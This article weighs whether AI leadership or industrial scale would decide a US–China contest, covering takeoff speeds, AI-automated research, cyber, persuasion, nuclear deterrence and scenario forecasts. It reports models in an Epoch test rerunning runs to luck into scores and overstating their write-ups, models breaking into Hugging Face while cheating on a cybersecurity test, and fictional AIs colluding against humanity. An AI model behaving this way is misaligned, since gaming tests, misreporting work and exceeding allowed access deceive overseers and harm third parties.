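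Davidson adds that such an effort would conflict with American values if it excluded other democracies and made everyone poorer. A small group that seized power in a coup might have fewer scruples and more control over what companies sold abroad.

Davidson discussed the subject again with William MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast. They discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure matches recent history, in which output has doubled about every 30 years. If technology advances along with output, a country with twice its rival's output is 30 years ahead at today's pace.

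But American GDP is about eight times Britain's, and the same reasoning would put British technology 90 years behind. It is nowhere near that far behind, because British companies buy, copy and help to develop the same technology as American ones. A lead in output would become a decades-long lead in technology only if technology barely spread between the two countries.

### Two speeds, four combinations

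AI and industry don't have to speed up together. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, divides forecasters into two camps. One expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months, followed by an industrial explosion that gathers speed. The other expects AI, technology and industry to accelerate together over five to 20 years, driven mostly by chips and robots. The first camp tends to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and the second from economics.

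Software takeoff speed and physical doubling time can vary separately, because labs can improve AI software without waiting for new factories. AI could therefore far surpass human ability in a year when the number of factories barely changes.

| Software takeoff | Physical doubling time | Likely advantage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: months | Fast: a few months | AI leader | It can double its industry several times, with better designs, before its rival has similar AI |
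| Fast: months | Slow: a year or more | Unclear | It has far better technology but few extra factories |
| Slow: years | Fast: a few months | Whichever country automates first | A lead of months is worth several doublings, but better AI may not be what starts the growth |
| Slow: years | Slow: a year or more | Manufacturing leader | Its rival cannot grow much before the AI lead disappears |

The second row is the hardest to judge, and current estimates suggest the situation it describes would follow an intelligence explosion, at least at first. The AI leader's better technology would have to make up for its shortage of machines. Suppose industry doubles every year, the rival has twice as much of it, and AI makes each of the leader's machines 1.7 times as productive. The lead required then falls from 12 months to less than three, but it rises again as the rival copies the designs. Much also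 depends on whether very advanced AI could shorten the doubling time, or give its owner power in ways that don't require many factories.

The combination in the third row is less likely, since industry would probably need very advanced technology to double every few months. If it did happen, China might be the first to start growing that fast, despite having weaker AI. Its models would only need to be good enough to run factories, and it already has more robots for them to control.

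Chips are an important exception to China's advantage in the fourth row. People who expect a slow takeoff think much of the acceleration will come from a feedback loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for self-improving software. Frontier AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Each doubling of investment in chips has produced about five times as much computing power. The factories this loop depends on belong mainly to partners of the United States, so China would have to solve its chip shortage to benefit fully from a slow takeoff.

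### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI now does much of the work in leading labs, but that alone does not make a fast takeoff likely. Researchers might use AI to write a lot of code that adds little, or they might still have to wait for experiments. The share of work done by AI, the speedup in research and a self-sustaining explosion in AI progress therefore have to be measured separately.

#### How much of the work AI does

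AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since introduced a broader index, which rates how much AI does of each of about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26 percent of internal AI R&D") reports that AI led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude did the rating, so the index may reflect the model's own blind spots.

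According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research staff used AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and AI still did very little high-level planning. Researchers also ran more experiments, though OpenAI notes that its compute had grown too.

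#### How much faster research goes

AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had extensive access to the company. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR stresses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company can also speed up by buying chips and hiring people, so the doubling may not be entirely due to AI.

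In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five. Anthropic had claimed in the spring that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold improvement, roughly ten times what it had observed, but Redwood Research was very sceptical of that claim. If AI caused most of the doubling that METR found, the lower figures are probably closer to the truth.

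#### Can AI invent new methods?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI of whether models could do a whole research project by themselves. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them for a new way to improve a trained model. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

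Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains from repeating runs. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that probably remembered the paper came closer but still fell short.

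This is good evidence that the models could not yet replace a team of AI researchers, but weaker evidence that they could not speed one up, since people can choose the ideas and check the results. The test also covered only one invention, and Epoch found that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology also identifies lack of creativity and lack of judgement as current limits, and it plans to keep testing whether better training can overcome them.

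#### What growth models predict

If AI did take over all AI research, the next question is whether progress would keep speeding up. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software provides more research labour. Progress then accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than research labour grows.

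Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

In this model, a constant lead in months becomes much more valuable. At today's pace, software that is six months ahead is about 2.5 times as efficient. Suppose two countries followed the same accelerating path six months apart, with equal compute and no copying. After 17 months, the leader would have completed nine doublings and its rival only 3.3, so the leader's software would be about 50 times as efficient as its rival's. A fast software takeoff could give the United States a very large technological advantage, even if it had no time to build many factories.

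The estimates are too uncertain to make this a firm forecast. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for r extends well below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more chips. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, though labs can improve a model in other ways between runs.

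*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simpler equation combines. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A lab could run millions of AI workers and still depend on a few human experts. The model addresses only the question of when AI can replace human thinking. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and limits on that compute could slow research even after AI replaces human thinking.

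AI is speeding up research, but no one has yet shown that it can sustain that acceleration without more people and chips. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are approaching it. Their group includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as prominent academics who warn about AI's dangers. The evidence makes the first two rows of the table worth taking seriously but does not rule out the others.

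### Could a country lose the AI race and still win?

Davidson and MacAskill also discussed whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do the work humans do, and still achieve industrial dominance, and why such states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. That advantage is easiest to argue for in investment and construction, because a government that can hold down consumption, take land and overrule local objections can put more of its output into factories and build them sooner.

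Suppose, using Binder's growth rates, that the AI leader starts two years early but reinvests only half its output and doubles every 20 months. Its rival starts at twice the leader's initial size, reinvests everything and doubles every year. By the time the rival starts, the leader has grown 2.3-fold and is slightly ahead. The rival overtakes it six months later and keeps pulling away. A difference in investment can therefore erase a lead much longer than any the United States has had in AI software.

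The example assumes the AI leader would keep consuming half its output while it fell behind. Binder expects competition to push countries to reinvest most of what they produce, and argued in the interview with Moorhouse that this pressure makes a choice to grow slowly hard to sustain. Democracies have also cut consumption sharply in wartime. An authoritarian advantage would therefore matter most in the first few years, before voters and companies elsewhere understood how much they had to lose.

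China's record shows that an authoritarian government can build advanced industries. China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, and its companies are competitive or dominant in electric vehicles, clean energy and commercial drones, according to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). But one country's success cannot show that authoritarian rule caused it. Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* stresses that such governments are not necessarily better at innovation than democracies, which still have leading universities and companies at the technological frontier. China's growth has also slowed significantly.

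It also matters whether growth relies on existing technology or new inventions. According to an essay published by the IMF (2025), Europe's planned and closely coordinated economies did well after the Second World War while they were catching up with American technology, but struggled from the 1970s, when they had to rely more on innovation. The early stages of an industrial explosion might resemble catching up, because Binder's doublings need no new inventions and a government would know roughly what to build. But if AI kept producing better machines, the same government could put huge sums into factories that were obsolete before they opened. An authoritarian state would therefore have its best chance if software advanced slowly or its designs were easy to copy.

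## Could an AI leader gain dominance without building much?

If AI advances quickly while industry still takes a year or more to double, the AI leader will have to win with software and the machines it already has. It might attack its rivals' computer networks, plan military operations better, influence their citizens, make other countries depend on its AI services, or find and disable nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of success. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most disputes, but they would keep their nuclear deterrent. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome that deterrent too and decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage.

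### Cyberattacks

To cripple a country through its networks, AI would have to find unknown flaws in many different systems, use them to get in, stay hidden and then strike everywhere at about the same time. Models can already find flaws and get in. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help check what the models had done in both networks and to other companies (OpenAI, 2026).

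Epoch AI argues that earlier tests had already pointed to this level of skill. Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of a company network, a task that would have taken human experts several working days. In another test, Sol found new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

The incident is good evidence that AI can break into a real company, but weak evidence that it could shut down a country. A power grid consists of many separately run systems, some with old equipment and manual controls, and an attacker would need to get into most of them unnoticed. The attack would take little more than data centres, but exploiting it might take ships, troops or missiles ready to act before power was restored.

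Defenders can use AI too. Epoch thinks the most capable models have mostly helped defenders so far, because companies restrict access to them and people are disclosing and patching far more serious flaws. A rival could also disconnect its most important systems or threaten to retaliate by other means. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

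The damage from a cyberattack lasts only until engineers repair it and close the holes the attackers used. But even a temporary shutdown could matter in a close race. If an attack stopped a rival's industry from growing for three months, a nine-month head start would become 12 months, just enough to match a rival twice as large if industry doubled every year. The leader would have to stop nearly all of its rival's growth for the whole three months, though, and prevent a similar attack on its own industry. RAND suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the initial race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition that follows.

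### Intelligence and military planning

The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with 80,000 Hours. AI that examined all of them could locate more targets and compare more plans using existing satellites and sensors, so a rival might not notice the change.

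The country would still need weapons to act on what the AI found. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), RAND advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders). Mass means large numbers of weapons, so part of this advice depends on factories.

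A rival could respond by feeding the AI false information. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine," according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist expects this to help preserve nuclear deterrence, while Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among the superweapons an AI leader might have. Geist's view seems more plausible where a country is just trying to hide its forces, because it only has to create enough doubt to make an attack too risky.

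Even a large advantage in technology and information may not produce the political result a country wants. The United States had such an advantage in Vietnam and against the Taliban, and it lost both wars.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can outdo skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The most skilled human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far people's opinions moved, compared with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

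| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's position (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

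The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with less than 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations.

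Few people outside an experiment would spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy, so *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After the voters had four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

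Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert effect would equal about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open effect about 21 points.

The covert method had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to use it. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users in the covert group never encountered it, although the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. Even among users who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A more forceful campaign would be easier to notice, and outside auditors could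 look for it by checking whether the chatbot's answers to the same questions had changed.

A shift of one point could decide a close election, but the winner would still have to govern through ministries, courts and an army that the AI does not control. China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, and they can block foreign chatbots. To control China through persuasion, an American AI would have to win over a few senior officials who have good reason to distrust it. Neither study tested this. Persuasion might matter more in countries that already rely on American models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

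### Selling AI services

A country whose AI ran other countries' factories, banks and ministries could threaten to switch that AI off. It would need chips and data centres, which the United States has, and customers without a good alternative. The 18-day ban on foreign use of Claude Fable 5 showed that such a threat is credible, but customers who take it seriously can look for other suppliers. The threat would work best against allies without frontier models of their own and worst against China, which has strong models and could withhold rare earths in return.

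Wealth alone has given countries little power over nuclear-armed opponents. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage has been enough to make Russia or North Korea give way on the issues they care about most. Selling AI could therefore help the United States hold a coalition together, but it probably wouldn't give the United States control over China.

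### Could AI break nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the threat from AI in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they described three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and forces, or shoot down the missiles the rival launched in response.

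Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but covering the oceans might take millions of sensors, some in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker would have to find every submarine, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

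AI has a better chance of finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles. Armies parade these trucks in public, so there are plenty of images for training a model to recognise them. But the defender has cheap ways to respond that don't require AI as good as the attacker's, such as putting nets over roads, driving faster and building decoys.

AI could help an attacker break into a nuclear command network, but probably could not disable all of it. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to launch a retaliatory strike automatically.

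Missile defence would have to stop almost every missile that survived a first strike. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

An attack would have to be extremely reliable to destroy a country's entire nuclear arsenal. Suppose the country has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only about 5 percent (0.99^300). Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance that at least one survived would be about one in four.

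Experts disagree about whether destroying most of an enemy's arsenal would benefit the attacker. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that the attacker would not have won. Supporters of "damage limitation," which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, an AI leader could make more credible threats even if its first strike could not destroy every weapon.

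#### The case that deterrence could fail

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because breaking it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. A country with much better AI could then afford satellites that search the oceans with radar and lasers, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also destroy silos using smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

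Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. It comes from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research, engineering and administration. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The saving could be larger, because production costs also include some engineers' pay and military suppliers have more paperwork to automate. But even a tenfold cut would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a defence worth building, interceptors cost $100,000, which would require a hundredfold cut.

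The number of interceptors makes the problem worse. Design costs per unit shrink as production grows, so a system with tens of thousands of interceptors would leave less design cost for AI to save and require more spending on materials and assembly. Breaking deterrence this way would therefore take a great deal of manufacturing, which a rival could watch while building more missiles and decoys.

#### If AI advances too fast for rivals to adapt

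Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive gradual progress in AI, but they are less sure about a fast takeoff. The outcome would depend on whether the leader could turn AI into a military advantage faster than the threatened country could protect its weapons. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, although never good enough for a disarming strike.

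The greatest danger may come from software that makes better sense of data the leader already collects, because the leader would not need to build new sensors that the rival could notice. But to coerce the rival, the leader would have to reveal roughly what its AI could do, and the rival could then move its launchers or send more submarines to sea. If the leader kept the capability secret and attacked, its president would be risking the country's survival on a system that nobody could fully test. Even when the United States was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

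Deterrence could become more dangerous even if it still worked. In a study covered by Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), RAND warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might make a country feel much less secure and destabilise a crisis. A frightened government might let junior officers launch weapons or decide to fire at the first warning, making accidental war more likely.

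### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI leader would probably not get far enough to use a strategic monopoly. Suppose a country set 10,000 copies of a model to work on AI research, each 100 times as fast as a human. The country might dominate everyone else if it kept control of the result, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't, so rivals would have a reason to stop the project.

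The group calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Putting the chips underground would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave the project open to hackers and insiders. If every country expected sabotage, none would make an open bid for dominance.

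This argument matters for a country with more factories and weaker AI. Such a country would not have to match the leader's models as long as it could reach the leader's data centres with hackers or missiles.

Countries have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage can delay a determined government without stopping it.

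Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves step by step, and it is hard to say which step justifies an attack. Rivals may also be unable to see how far a project has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal understates this difficulty. An attack might fail, or the victim might rebuild elsewhere. The threat may not be believable either, because China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

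Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project under threat as by carrying on until a rival wrecks it, so it has little reason to give up.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works by prevention, so it does not need the certain retaliation that nuclear deterrence needs. They propose fully automated AI research as a clear reason to act, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can work, since nobody has tested exactly which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response. Even a government determined to continue would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

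The reply is strongest on retaliation and weakest on when rivals should act. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, and a company could move to full automation so gradually that outsiders couldn't tell when it had crossed a line. Better security would make the problem more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A rival that could neither see inside a project nor quietly disrupt it would have to either accept the risk or start a war.

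RAND researchers have proposed less aggressive alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops advanced AI first. China could follow the same strategy. Much of what would protect it, such as backup power equipment, mobile launchers and decoys, does not require the best AI, and its factories could make these in large numbers.

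## What do scenario forecasts assume about the contest?

A scenario forecast tells one possible future as a story to show how AI, factories and governments might affect one another. The ending is usually the least informative part, because a story that depends on ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true. The assumptions are more useful because readers can check them against events and ask whether a different assumption would have changed the winner. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), presents its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policies, not as predictions.

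### A lead of two months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known of these scenarios. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and its best models are about six months behind. By August 2027 China's share has fallen to 10 percent, while OpenBrain has 20 percent and all American companies combined have 70 percent. China's one advantage is that almost all of its compute goes to a single project.

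In the scenario, China makes up for its weaker models by stealing the weights of Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of 25 servers in less than two hours. But China's DeepCent still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. In August it is two months behind. AI makes its algorithmic progress ten times as fast as human researchers could, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. The United States then catches the last Chinese spy, so China has to train its own models from then on.

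In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that speed, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace, although OpenBrain is also approaching the limits of its current methods.

In *AI 2027*, China's factories matter too late to rescue it. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. The United States and China don't set up special economic zones until 2028. In these zones, AI plans the factories and instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo and colleagues modelled this on the conversion of car factories in the Second World War. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the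 world makes it grow faster.

This is a very fast build-up. About one year after superintelligence, factories are making robots of various kinds at a rate of 12 million a year, while Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years. The difference comes from assuming that superintelligent AI would design cheaper robots and manage every detail of their production.

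Even at that growth rate, the United States would not outproduce China. If industry doubles in a year, a three-month head start adds only 19 percent to American industry, while China's manufacturing sector is about 60 percent larger than America's. In *AI 2027*, the American advantage comes from what better AI could do directly. China's leader fears that American AI could easily bring down the Chinese government and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses. Because the scenario describes a country gaining dominance without building much, it hardly tests the argument that manufacturing scale matters more.

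In this version, the American and Chinese AIs both have goals of their own, and they make a deal with each other at humanity's expense. Their joint successor kills almost everyone in 2030, so the United States does not win here either. In the other ending, the American project slows down to make its AI controllable, then uses its stronger position to bargain with China's AI.

### The same world at two speeds

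*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (November 2025) is a scenario by Romeo Dean, who helped write *AI 2027*. Dean wrote it in three Sundays and warns that it is not very well researched. But its two endings start from the same world and differ in takeoff speed, so it isolates the effect of that assumption better than most scenarios do.

In one scenario forecast, China has 200 million robots in 2032 and the United States has 40 million. Each country has spent about $400 billion on them, but a Chinese robot costs $2,000 and an American one costs $10,000. China has also been mass-producing advanced chips with its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines since 2031. In January 2033, a leading American company fully automates its coding.

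In the fast branch, the company's AI matches the best human researchers within about two months of that point. It then invents algorithms that need only about a thousandth as much data, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the summer. Chinese spies can pass on the company's code, but China cannot quickly repeat a training run that took more than six months and used huge amounts of customer data. China's 200 million robots do not have time to affect the outcome. The United States gets superintelligence first, but the AI later loses interest in people and eventually destroys the Earth.

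In the slow branch, AI improves by learning on the job, so progress depends on how widely a country can deploy it. China has more robots to learn from and five times as many researchers. Its chip output doubles every year from 2031, while output in the Western supply chain grows 1.6-fold a year. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, with the United States four months behind. The Chinese AI takes charge of nearly a billion robots, and their number then doubles every month. It also builds air defences that can stop intercontinental missiles, and the United States surrenders.

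Even in the slow branch, China wins the AI race first, with help from its factories, and then prevails through superintelligence rather than by using more machines to beat better American AI. The branch therefore supports the claim that manufacturing can produce a lead in AI given enough time, but not that it can make up for a lasting deficit.

Dean's chip figures also give China a weaker advantage than the plot needs. In early 2031, China makes half as much computing power as the Western supply chain, and three years of growth at the stated rates would only bring it level. China does benefit from lower prices. A chip equal to an H100 costs an American company $2,500 and a Chinese company $500, so American companies spend two to three times as much on chips as Chinese companies but get only 40 to 60 percent as much computing power. But $1,500 of the American price is profit for suppliers.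 If the American government made suppliers sell at cost, American companies could buy 1 to 1.5 times as much computing power as Chinese companies.

After talking to experts, Dean now gives China only about a 30 percent chance of mastering lithography as early as it does in the story. He also now expects China to have four to ten times as many robots as the United States. The story's ratio of five is near the bottom of that range, so this change mostly helps China, though slower progress in lithography would hurt it.

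One reader thought the story made industrial superiority too decisive, because a losing country could still threaten its rival with an engineered disease or a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. Another questioned how much China's fivefold lead in energy would matter, estimating that enough solar panels and batteries to run a $20,000 AI chip almost around the clock would cost about $4,100. A data-centre company could afford that, but another reader replied that American rules often stop people from building power plants where they need them.

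### Policies and customers

Other scenarios put less weight on takeoff speed. Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match a major American advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China deploys them faster.

The two scenarios differ because of American policy. The United States gets the long lead if it stops chip smuggling, closes Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and acts against distillation. Anthropic leaves out the cases that would test this reasoning, in which China catches up despite strict controls or falls behind despite loose ones. Leaving them out makes policy look more decisive than it may be. Anthropic would also gain from the policies it recommends, which include promoting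 American AI abroad, though that does not make its argument wrong.

The gloomier scenario is also close to the present, since a lead of "a few months" would be only slightly smaller than today's. The more ambitious claim is that better enforcement could double or triple today's lead within two years.

Neither version gives a rate of physical growth. Manufacturing matters mainly through adoption, or how quickly companies and the government put AI to use. Anthropic considers model quality most important in the competition, but accepts that a country with slightly worse models could win by adopting them faster. Its concern about faster adoption includes China's plans to use AI in robots and other machines.

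OpenAI's intelligence team makes adoption one of its two main variables, along with compute. A listing in OpenAI's *The Prompt* (2025), the company's newsletter, describes the resulting futures as some led by the United States and some by China. *AI Global Scenario-Planning* sets out four of them for the following two years:

- In "America's AI Century", the United States solves its infrastructure problems and leads in compute, models and adoption.
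- In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown put China ahead in all three.
- In "The US Standard", China gains compute, but American companies have better models and win more customers through trust and alliances.
- In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute, but China wins customers with cheaper and more adaptable AI.

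The last two matter most here, because a country's progress in compute does not bring it the most customers. Having the most customers does not guarantee power either, since a country could sell AI to half the world and still be unable to build more robots or weapons than its rival. OpenAI sells AI and would profit from American efforts to promote it abroad. A commentary from a Chinese perspective, published with the text, gives "China's AI+ World" a 40 percent chance, more than any other future, but offers no calculation.

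Assumptions can be harder to notice in a formal model than in a story. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, Qian and Liu (2025) simulated the Chinese and US economies and found that China might catch up with or partly overtake the United States. They estimated each country's initial number of AI agents from the number of people who use generative AI at work. China therefore starts with 149.5 million agents and the United States with 44.5 million, although the United States has about seven times as much compute. If they had estimated the number of agents from compute, the United States would have started far ahead.

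### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Takeoff | Lead | Physical growth | Copying | Winner | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
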